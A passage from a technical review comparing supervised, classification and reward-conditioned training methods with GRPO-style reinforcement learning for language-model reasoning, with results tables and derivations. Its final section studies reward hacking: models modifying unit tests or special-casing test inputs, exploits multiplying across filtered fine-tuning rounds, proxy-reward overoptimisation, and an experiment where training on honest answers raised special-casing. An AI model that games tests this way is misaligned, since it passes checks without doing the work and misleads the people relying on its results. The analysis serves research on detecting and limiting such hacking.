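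On fresh rollouts, NFT is exactly GRPO if each problem is weighted by $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$. In the example this weight is 1.73, and the rollouts get +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in GRPO. Weighting by $1-r$ gives GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Both weightings did better than equal weights, probably because equal weights favour easy problems. With equal weights, the expected update is $\nabla r$ multiplied by $1/(1-r)$, which is 10 at a success rate of 90% and about 1.02 at 2%.

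NFT and GRPO differ on stale rollouts. When GRPO would clip the gradient of a correct token, NFT keeps it and gives it the constant weight that SFT would use.

The experiments train each method for about 5,000 gradient steps with the same data, software and general settings. These are the averages over six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
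| Filtered fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Chen and colleagues ran each method three or four times on the 7-billion-parameter model, and NFT matched DAPO in both speed and final accuracy. These runs are the best evidence of repeatability for any of these classification-style losses. They show that NFT is about as dependable as a good policy-gradient method, with no sign that it is more dependable.

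Filtered fine-tuning alone achieved nearly 80% of NFT's improvement on the larger model. Entropy fell during filtered fine-tuning but rose during NFT. Failures may contribute most to the variety of a model's answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on wrong responses alone. Pass@k improved over the starting model at every $k$ up to 256 and often matched PPO and GRPO. Training on correct responses alone improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger $k$. PACS, REAL and NFT all train on failures, so comparing them with filtered fine-tuning can't separate the benefit of the classification loss from that of the extra data.

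### DisCO

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, borrow from a branch of supervised learning that trains a system to rank positive examples above negative ones. They first show that GRPO already does this. With 0/1 rewards, its objective for one problem equals

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(\text{average score of correct responses}-\text{average score of wrong responses}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the success rate and the scores are clipped probability ratios. The square root is the factor that *Goldilocks RL* also derives, and it shrinks the contrast between right and wrong on very hard and very easy problems.

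DisCO removes the square root and replaces the clipped ratios with unclipped scores, either the average log-probability of the tokens or their average ratio. With log-probabilities and fresh rollouts, and ignoring the division by length, the average gradient is $\nabla\log p$ over correct responses and $\nabla\log(1-p)$ over wrong ones. DisCO's update is the difference between them, which is the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of success. REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$ and MaxRL follows the gradient of $\log p$, so all three are policy gradients that weight problems differently.

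Without clipping, DisCO needs another way to keep the policy close to the data. It limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, an approach that reinforcement learning researchers developed before PPO. DisCO therefore takes its objective from supervised learning but its proposed source of stability from reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues report that DisCO beat GRPO by an average of 7% and DAPO by 6% on six mathematics tests, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DisCO with responses of up to 8,000 tokens also beat a GRPO model trained with 24,000. In a preliminary experiment, they removed only the square root from GRPO and kept its clipping. The share of problems that the model always solved rose faster, and the share it never solved fell. This version is still a policy-gradient method, so at least part of DisCO's gain comes from weighting problems differently and not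 from adopting a supervised loss.

### How fair the comparisons are

All of these results come from the teams that proposed the methods, and all involve Qwen models, or models derived from them, working on mathematics. Only NFT has results above 8 billion parameters, and there DAPO finished slightly ahead. These results provide very little evidence about whether a classification loss would help a much larger model, or one that uses tools for hours.

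The choice of baseline affects the size of the gains. In the REAL experiments, DAPO beat GRPO by 2.8 points on one set of training problems and lost to it by 2.9 on the other. In the NFT experiments, it beat GRPO by 1.7 points. These swings are larger than REAL's lead over GSPO in every column of the table. At 7 billion parameters, Zhai and colleagues copied the scores for GRPO, DAPO and TRPA from earlier publications, so differences in software and settings may have contributed. They copied some scores from the DisCO paper but left DisCO itself out of their tables.

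PACS has no comparison with GSPO, DAPO or the leave-one-out policy gradient, the method most similar to it. Without that last comparison, it is unclear whether the gain over GRPO comes from the prediction errors, the class weights or the absence of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the 2025 version, removing the class weights lowered PACS's pass@32 score on AIME 2024 by 6.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the 2026 results, their effect at pass@1 on the same test was only about half a point.

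Tuning is also uneven. PACS's $\beta$ was the best of five values on the same kinds of benchmark used for its main results, and REAL's $\tau$ was the best of three on its own six tests. GRPO had no comparable search in either paper. Identical learning rates and batch sizes, as in the NFT comparison, make the conditions equal but don't show how well each method could perform with its own best settings.

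These runs were short, so they provide limited evidence about collapse. PACS trained for 120 steps on the 4-billion-parameter model and 320 on the larger one. REAL trained for 1,000 to 1,400 steps, with smaller batches. The Clip-Cov run described earlier failed only after step 3,600, though steps in different systems are not directly comparable. Apart from NFT's repeated runs, the evidence for stability comes from single training curves. None of the papers reports how many runs failed across a range of settings, which the SuperHF experiments measured.

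PACS would allow an unusually clean test of whether classification makes training more stable, because its score term without class weights becomes the leave-one-out policy gradient if the reference is reset before every update. Developers could reset the reference every step, every ten steps, every hundred or never, keeping everything else the same and running several seeds for each. If classification helps, fewer runs should fail as the gap between resets grows. PACS was unstable with a fixed reference, which suggests that more runs would fail when the gap is very long, but an intermediate gap might still be more stable than the plain policy gradient.

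## Conditioning the model on the reward

PACS, REAL and NFT all score a response by comparing the model with an older copy of itself. Reward conditioning needs no such comparison. Developers attach each response's reward to its prompt as a label, train on all the responses with the ordinary SFT loss, and ask for a high reward when they use the model. With $r$ for the label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})\right]$$

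In the eight-rollout example, two rollouts are labeled "correct" and six "wrong", and all eight get a weight of +1. The loss has no negative weights and no importance ratio, and its target stays fixed on a stored dataset. If any method that learns from rewards inherits the stability of supervised training, this one should.

### Rewards as commands

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 under the name upside-down reinforcement learning. His method takes the desired reward as input and predicts the action, whereas value-based methods predict the reward from the action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned this into a practical algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which each command sets a target reward and a time in which to earn it. An agent that earns only 3 points in 50 steps still provides a correct example for the command to earn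 3 points in 50 steps, so even poor attempts are useful for training. On some tasks the algorithm matched or beat long-established ones.

Kumar and colleagues, who developed their reward-conditioned policies at the same time, show where the improvement comes from. They maximise expected reward while limiting how far the distribution of attempts can move from the old one, $p_\mu$. The solution multiplies the old probability of each attempt $\tau$ by $\exp(Z/\beta)$, where $Z$ is its total reward. This splits into two parts:

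$$p^*(\tau\mid Z)=p_\mu(\tau\mid Z),\qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\mu(Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta)$$

Among attempts that earn the same reward, the best policy chooses exactly as the old policy did, so plain imitation can learn this behavior. All the improvement comes from conditioning the model on higher rewards. This method uses an exponential weight to choose which reward to condition on, while *DRIFT* puts the same weight into the loss.

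The agent picks a target reward, makes an attempt, and labels the attempt with the reward it actually earned. It then trains on a queue of recent attempts and raises its targets. The more effective of the two versions uses advantages as labels instead of total rewards. That version needs a value function, a component that GRPO removes, and trains it partly on the function's own estimates.

Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applied the idea to stored data. It treats a recorded game or robot run as a sequence of states, actions and the total reward still to come, and trains a transformer to predict the actions. To run the trained model, a user sets a target total reward, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, reward conditioning has succeeded mostly with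 this combination of transformers and stored data.

### Labels for language models

Quark, which Ximing Lu and colleagues published in 2022, samples responses from a language model, sorts them into groups by reward and labels each group. It trains the model on all the groups, with a KL penalty towards the original model, then samples new responses conditioned on the highest-reward label and repeats. Lu and colleagues used it to reduce toxic and repetitive text.

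Hindsight relabelling rewrites the instruction instead of adding a score. Suppose the instruction asks for a correct answer and the model gives a wrong one. Developers change the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so that the response matches it. The method comes from robotics, where a robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach where it ended up.

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) moved the labels into pretraining. They automatically scored passages of the training text, for instance for toxicity, tagged each as good or bad, and put the good tag first when generating text. Tagging balanced behaviour and ability better than the other methods they tried, including deleting the bad passages. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay in favour of tagging, cites this as evidence that models should see labelled examples of bad behaviour as well as good.

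The evidence is weaker for reasoning. Most text isn't toxic, so Korbak and colleagues had plenty of good examples, but correct solutions to hard problems are rare, and the model has to generate them itself.

### What asking for success yields

Let $P(r\mid x,y)$ be the chance that response $y$ receives reward $r$. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the labelled data perfectly learns

$$\pi(y\mid x,r)=\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(r\mid x,y)}{P(r\mid x)}$$

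With 0/1 rewards, conditioning on a reward of 1 targets the same reward-weighted distribution as filtered fine-tuning. Training on failures therefore doesn't change the target, but it could help the model reach it, since the same parameters learn from both successes and failures, and the contrast between them may show which features of a response matter.

Suppose a model uses one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the first succeeds in 20% of attempts and the second in 80%. Overall success is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=26\%$. Of the successes, $0.18/0.26=69\%$ come from the first method and 31% from the second. A model conditioned on success will use the methods in those proportions, so it succeeds $0.69\times0.2+0.31\times0.8=38\%$ of the time, while always using the second method would give 80%.

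In the stored attempts, the second method works four times as often as the first. But a model conditioned on success reproduces the mix of methods behind past successes, and most of those successes came from the first method because the model used it so much more often.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) derives the exact size of the gain. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their average. In the example that is $0.0324/0.0676=0.48$, and success does rise by 48%, from 26% to 38%. The same number is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Exact conditioning on success therefore can't make the policy worse than the one that generated the data. When it fails to help, the policy has barely changed, which developers can check without collecting new rollouts.

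This is a form of stability, but it can come with almost no progress. In Russo's example, the old policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

### Sampling again

To get beyond 38%, developers must sample from the conditioned model, label the new responses and train again. Repeating this with exact updates takes the success rate from 26% to 38%, 58%, 73% and 78%. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. Their bound for single choices guarantees that the example is within one percentage point of 80% after five rounds. With Russo's two nearly equal options, the model would need about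 110 rounds to choose the better one 90% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for longer tasks, and the proofs assume exact updates, without sampling noise.

Sampling new rollouts also brings back the feedback loop. If the model generates them under the label "correct", the successful ones keep that label, and the first update on them follows the REINFORCE gradient, as in filtered fine-tuning. The failures receive the label "wrong" and add a second supervised task. Reward conditioning on new rollouts therefore probably has the same entropy problems as filtered fine-tuning, although training on failures might change how severe they are.

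Repeated rounds can even make the policy worse if the rollouts come from different requests. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitation conditioned on outcomes doesn't necessarily improve a policy. For example, a model might always use the 80% method when asked for success and the 20% method when asked for failure. If developers pool equal numbers of both kinds of rollout, 80% of the successes come from the better method. After retraining on the pool, the model uses that method only 80% of the time when asked for success, so its success rate on those requests falls from 80% to 68%. Russo's guarantee still holds, because the pool as a whole succeeded only 50% of the time. Sampling only under requests for success avoids the problem.

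### When the data contain too few successes

A model can't learn what a high reward looks like if its training data contain hardly any. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, make this precise. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of attempts, from any starting point, that earned the reward we ask for. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result, and let $H$ be the number of steps. If the request also falls by each reward the agent collects, then with unlimited data the policy's average reward falls short of the request by at most

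$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero, so the agent gets the reward we ask for if the data contain examples of it.

With limited data, coverage matters even without randomness. A second theorem in the same paper bounds the reward lost to imperfect fitting, and this bound also grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, which is 50 if 2% of attempts succeed. This is because the training loss averages over all the labels, but the user only asks for success. In this example, 98% of the training examples are failures, so a low supervised loss doesn't guarantee a good policy.

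Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a deterministic task with $H$ steps in which learning a policy better than the original takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or ten billion for 20 steps. The agent chooses between two routes. The better route gives a higher reward, but only if the agent keeps choosing a rare action, so most moderately successful attempts come from the worse route. Conditioning on a moderate reward therefore favours the worse route, and the data almost never contain a reward high enough to reveal the better one. Q-learning and related methods avoid this by combining information from separate steps, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the amount of data filtered imitation needs grows at a similar rate to that for reward conditioning.

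### When luck looks like skill

If the same action can lead to different rewards, a high reward may be luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling task that has three options. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is also a gamble that loses on average. The training data contain each option equally often. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, one in three took the second option, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 also chooses that option one time in three and averages −0.17. More data won't help, because the attempts in which the second option lost are labelled with their losses instead of 1.

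Asking the model for the highest possible reward can lower its average reward. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky one gives 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. Because only the risky option ever gives 1, a model asked for 1 always takes it and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would solve this problem, but we would have to know to ask for it.

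Paster and colleagues instead label each attempt with the average reward of similar attempts. They group the attempts so that knowing the group doesn't help predict the environment's random events. On the gambling task, their method reached the best possible score of 1.0, while ordinary reward conditioning averaged −0.02. On 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary reward conditioning and 0.70 for a strong value-based method.

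*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the learned policies and their values change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random, so a little randomness doesn't necessarily do much harm. The examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues probably don't contradict this, because the requested reward in those examples also becomes rarer as the randomness shrinks.

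### Prompts, tools and graders

Writing an answer to a text prompt is a deterministic task in this sense, because choosing a token only adds that token to the text. If a program then checks the answer, the same response always gets the same reward, so luck in the environment can't explain why a response was labeled "correct".

In the two-method example, an exact model would then still use the methods in proportions of 69% and 31%, but it would carry out each one only in the ways that had passed the checker, so it would always succeed. The 38% figure applies only if success within a method is a matter of chance.

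The guarantee of perfect success applies only to problems in the training data. Suppose a model guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options and happens to be right. Repeating that guess would succeed every time on the same question, but guessing on new questions would succeed only a quarter of the time. If the model has learned which method to prefer but not how to carry it out better, its success rate on new problems may be closer to 38% than to 100%.

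Coverage is limited even with a perfect checker, because the training data has no example labeled "correct" for a problem the model has never solved. Conditioning on "correct" for that problem then relies on what the model learned from the label on other problems, which may or may not help.

When the model uses tools or talks to people, luck again affects the outcome. A search engine can return a different page, a server can time out, and a user can reply differently to the same question, so two identical decisions may get opposite labels.

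Noisy graders have the same effect. Suppose a model is correct 10% of the time, and a grader passes 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. Half of the passing responses are wrong, so asking for a pass gives a correct answer only 50% of the time. With numerical scores, asking for the top score also favours responses whose scores vary a lot. Russo warns that a high threshold can make conditioning more powerful while steering it away from the true objective. Developers could grade each response several times and use the average as its label, by analogy with Paster and colleagues' solution.

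Labels can also be written criticism, which gives more information than a number but is still noisy. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

### Tests on reasoning models

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test, which used written feedback as the label. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each mathematics problem eight times. The researchers kept one correct and one wrong response per problem, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on both. The Qwen model learned to write each response given the comment on it. When the trained model was used, its prompt included a positive comment. In a second stage, the model generated new responses to prompts with positive comments, GPT-5-nano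 commented on those responses, and training continued. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, stored responses | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback conditioning, stored responses | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback conditioning, then fresh responses | 38.7 | 47.8 |

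On stored data, conditioning on feedback did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from fresh sampling, with which conditioning performed about as well as GRPO. The GRPO runs used scores from GPT-5-nano rather than a program that checks answers, so the comparison doesn't show how conditioning would perform against GRPO with a verifiable reward.

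The model learned what the comments meant. On one mathematics test it scored 68.5% with a positive comment and 17.1% with a negative one. The original model scored 63.8%, so the negative comment lowered the score far more than the positive comment raised it.

Training became unstable when the positive comments included praise for concise answers. Responses kept getting shorter and the loss became erratic. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which short responses earn praise for being short, and training on that praise shortens them further. Removing comments about length fixed the problem. Every response had a positive weight and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, so this is a clear case of self-generated data destabilising supervised training.

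Larger batches worked better, even though they made the data staler. Taking four gradient steps on each batch gave 38.7% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 35.3% for one step on a batch a quarter of the size. This fits the idea that a supervised loss tolerates stale data, but the larger batches also gave the model more responses to learn from.

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO and adds reward labels to it. Zhong and colleagues trained models to complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns. After SFT on expert examples, a model's rollouts can be so alike that they all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. They instead trained the model on both successes labeled as high-reward and failures labeled as low-reward. During GRPO, they varied the labels within each group to prompt the model for success in some rollouts and failure in others.

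With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT followed by GRPO scored 48.75% on a tool-use test. Starting GRPO from the model trained on labels raised the score to 73.75%, and varying the labels during GRPO raised it to 85%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding scores were 35%, 46.25% and 48.75%. The overall scores are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests that the test had only 80 tasks, so the smaller differences mean little. Zhong and colleagues don't report how the model trained on labels scored before GRPO, which would show what conditioning achieves alone.

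Other recent tests on reasoning models seem scarce. *Scaling Multimodal Search and Recommendation with Small Language Models* (2025), which uses upside-down reinforcement learning to control generated text, says that the technique had not been widely explored in language-model training. Researchers have had little reason to try reward conditioning with 0/1 rewards, because it has the same target as filtered fine-tuning, which is simpler, and some may have tried it without publishing the results. The scarcity of tests therefore doesn't show that reward conditioning fails, but it leaves almost no evidence on whether the method stays stable over thousands of steps, with larger models or across random seeds. A useful experiment would train one model on correct rollouts alone and another on all rollouts with reward labels, generate new rollouts on the same schedule for both, and count how many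 runs fail.

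## Reward hacking under supervised objectives

A reward-conditioned model prompted for a passing answer will produce whatever tends to pass, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. Filtering, weighting and classification depend on the grader just as much. Some advocates still expect supervised methods to reduce reward hacking as well as collapse.

The clearest cases are in programming. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes models that modified unit tests to pass them. A simpler exploit is special-casing, in which the model writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

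### Why a supervised loss might help

One argument is that supervised updates reinforce exploits less strongly, because a model that imitates a fixed dataset should produce exploits no more often than they appear in the dataset. In a policy-gradient run on fresh rollouts, an exploit's probability can keep rising towards 1 if it is rewarded more reliably than honest work.

The model also stays closer to its data. A checker is most reliable on the kinds of response its developers anticipated, and a model that imitates selected samples from a reference policy will mostly produce responses similar to those samples. By the formula given earlier, a policy that reproduces only its own passing responses has a KL divergence of $-\log p$ from the starting policy. With a pass rate of 12%, that is 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An online run can move the policy much further from its starting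 point.

People can read a fixed dataset before training starts. If 1% of the solutions are exploits, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% are exploits, the chance falls to 26%. Developers who use policy gradients can read rollouts too, but in an online run the model has usually trained on them before anyone reads them.

Each of these protections is strongest when the model trains once on stored data, and weakens with every new batch the model generates.

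### How filtering multiplies an exploit

Suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts on a set of programming problems. In 100 of them, it passes the tests by solving the problem. In another 20, it passes by special-casing the tests, and the other 880 fail. Filtered fine-tuning keeps the 120 that passed, so the exploit's share rises from 2% of the rollouts to 17% of the training data.

Changing the loss does not prevent reward hacking, because genuine solutions and exploits receive the same reward. GRPO gives a passing rollout the same positive advantage whether it is a genuine solution or an exploit. PACS and REAL label both correct, and a reward-conditioned model learns a distribution in which one in six "correct" solutions is an exploit.

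Further rounds can raise the exploit's share again. In the example, about 10% of honest attempts pass (100 of 980), while the exploit always passes. Suppose the model fits each round's data exactly, keeps the same mix of honest attempts and exploits on new problems, and gets no better at solving them honestly. Each round then multiplies the odds of using the exploit by 9.8.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Honest solutions that pass |
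|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 17% | 25% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 70% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | 0.5% |

The pass rate climbs steadily while honest solutions almost disappear. If the first round also improved the model's problem-solving so that half of its honest attempts passed, the exploit would spread more slowly, from 17% to 29% and then 44%. It would stop spreading only if honest attempts passed as reliably as the exploit.

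Someone who read the first 120 passing solutions would very probably notice the 20 special cases. Removing them would stop the process, at least until the model found another exploit. The argument for inspection is strongest in cases like this one, where the exploit is common and easy to recognise.

Averages can also hide exploits that are concentrated on certain problems. On a problem the model can't solve, rollouts that rely on special cases may be the only ones that pass, in which case every training example for that problem is an exploit. Methods that give extra weight to rare successes, such as MaxRL, would also give it to these exploits.

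Repeated sampling amplifies checker errors that the model can learn to reproduce, but it removes random ones. Suppose the model answers correctly 10% of the time and the checker passes a random 2% of wrong answers. Of 1,000 rollouts, 100 correct and 18 wrong ones pass, so 15% of the training data is wrong, nearly the same share as before. But a wrong answer still has only a 2% chance of passing in the next round. Under the same idealised assumptions, the model would be right 85% of the time after one round and 99.6% after two.

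### Proxy reward and true reward

The best-known measurements of this effect predate reasoning models and concern learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to compare the reward a model was optimising with the reward people cared about. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as imperfect proxies.

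They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n selection, which samples $n$ responses, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and involves no training of the language model at all. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

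$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast optimisation helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly it starts to do harm. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still held for values up to 60,000.

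For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

At $n=16$ this is $2.77-0.94=1.8$ nats, and at $n=1{,}000$ it is only 5.9. Supervised methods often use this kind of selection to choose training data. SuperHF, for example, trains on the best of 16 responses. A model that learned to reproduce best-of-n responses would also reproduce their gold reward, including any decline. The decline can therefore occur without a policy gradient or any training loop.

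The results also weaken the argument from staying close to the data. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can increase KL divergence without worsening hacking, while a small change that targets the reward can worsen hacking with little increase in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The curves were much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher peak gold reward.

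Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early. The penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. If the same is true of supervised training, staying near the data reduces hacking mainly by limiting optimisation.

The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward has two main suggested causes. First, part of the proxy's score is noise, so selecting high-scoring responses partly selects those whose scores are too high by chance. If noise and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any gain in the proxy is real. This kind of error makes the gains smaller but can't turn them into losses. Second, the proxy may inaccurately score responses unlike those it was trained on, which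 probably explains the decline in true reward. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

More preference data improves the proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

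$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this ceiling. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 24%.

Within this model, the bound holds for every policy that learns from the comparisons, whatever its loss, including a supervised one. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on $M$ closely fitted the measured gains for both best-of-n and "policy tilting". Policy tilting shifts the reference policy towards responses with a high proxy reward, much like the target distribution in *DRIFT*.

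### Over-optimisation under DPO-type losses

DPO is a test case with an actual supervised loss and a fixed dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared it with IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. All three methods widen the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. IPO uses a squared error that pulls the scaled gap towards 1, while SLiC uses a hinge loss that falls to zero once the scaled gap reaches 1.

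They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss to vary how far the models could drift from the reference policy. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models drifted further, their win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. The runs with the most freedom to drift did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

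The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Of the three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), IPO was the least affected, with little or no decline in the largest model. This might be because IPO penalises a gap that is too wide, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. But SLiC also stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a fixed point, and it performed about as well as DPO, so a finite target isn't enough on its own to limit over-optimisation.

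The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. The fit therefore shows that the win rates rise and fall much as they do in reinforcement learning, but it is not evidence that DPO and PPO fail by the same mechanism.

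Rafailov and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which the preferences leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the dataset contains one judgement that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the model also gives them equal probability. Because neither judgement involves C, a policy that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. In a small simulated task with a single preference between two sequences of actions, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

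This undermines the argument that a model trained on fixed data stays near it. A healthy-looking loss also does little to help detect the problem. In the summarisation experiments, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses was closely related to its win rate among models of the same size. Correcting for response length, a feature these methods are known to exploit, changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

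Filtered fine-tuning trains only on positive examples, so it is less prone than DPO to likelihood displacement. The DPO results show that fixed data and a supervised loss don't prevent over-optimisation, but the risk may be lower for methods that only imitate.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, shows that fine-tuning a model on data with every exploit removed can still make it hack more.

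The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so the only way to pass every test was to special-case it. When instructed to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model special-cased in 28% of its responses. The researchers then sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones that solved the problem honestly, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They checked these by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the language model had missed.

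They fine-tuned the model on the honest examples in two ways. When they kept the instruction in the prompt, the model hacked less afterwards, as expected. When they removed it, the model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Every final answer in the training data was honest, and the two datasets differed only in the prompt.

The reasoning before the answers likely explains this result. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered writing a conditional to get around the incorrect test, then decided to implement the correct logic. Such reasoning is a response to the instruction when the prompt includes it, but training without the instruction teaches the model to think about passing the tests unprompted. The honest answers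 taught it comparatively little, since it already answered honestly most of the time.

Results from other models fit this explanation. Training on the same data without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates and so had more to learn from honest answers. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The effect therefore can't depend entirely on hidden patterns in GPT-4o-mini's writing that affect only that model.

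Training on honest answers without the instruction also produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacked answers with it. This comparison is less striking because, as one reader pointed out, the instruction justifies the hacks in the second case, so the model trained on them may learn to follow instructions more than to hack. Training only on the final programs, without the reasoning, would test the explanation better, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

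The experiment covers one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say the effect almost certainly isn't why today's leading models hack. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning uses the same prompt for sampling and training, but some methods change it. STaR, for example, includes the answers to difficult problems in the prompt when sampling but not when training. A reviewer who checks only final answers would miss any problematic reasoning in such data. Reading the reasoning helps but can still miss problems, since only two of ten randomly chosen traces looked clearly suspicious and seven looked harmless.

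### Noisy and self-generated rewards

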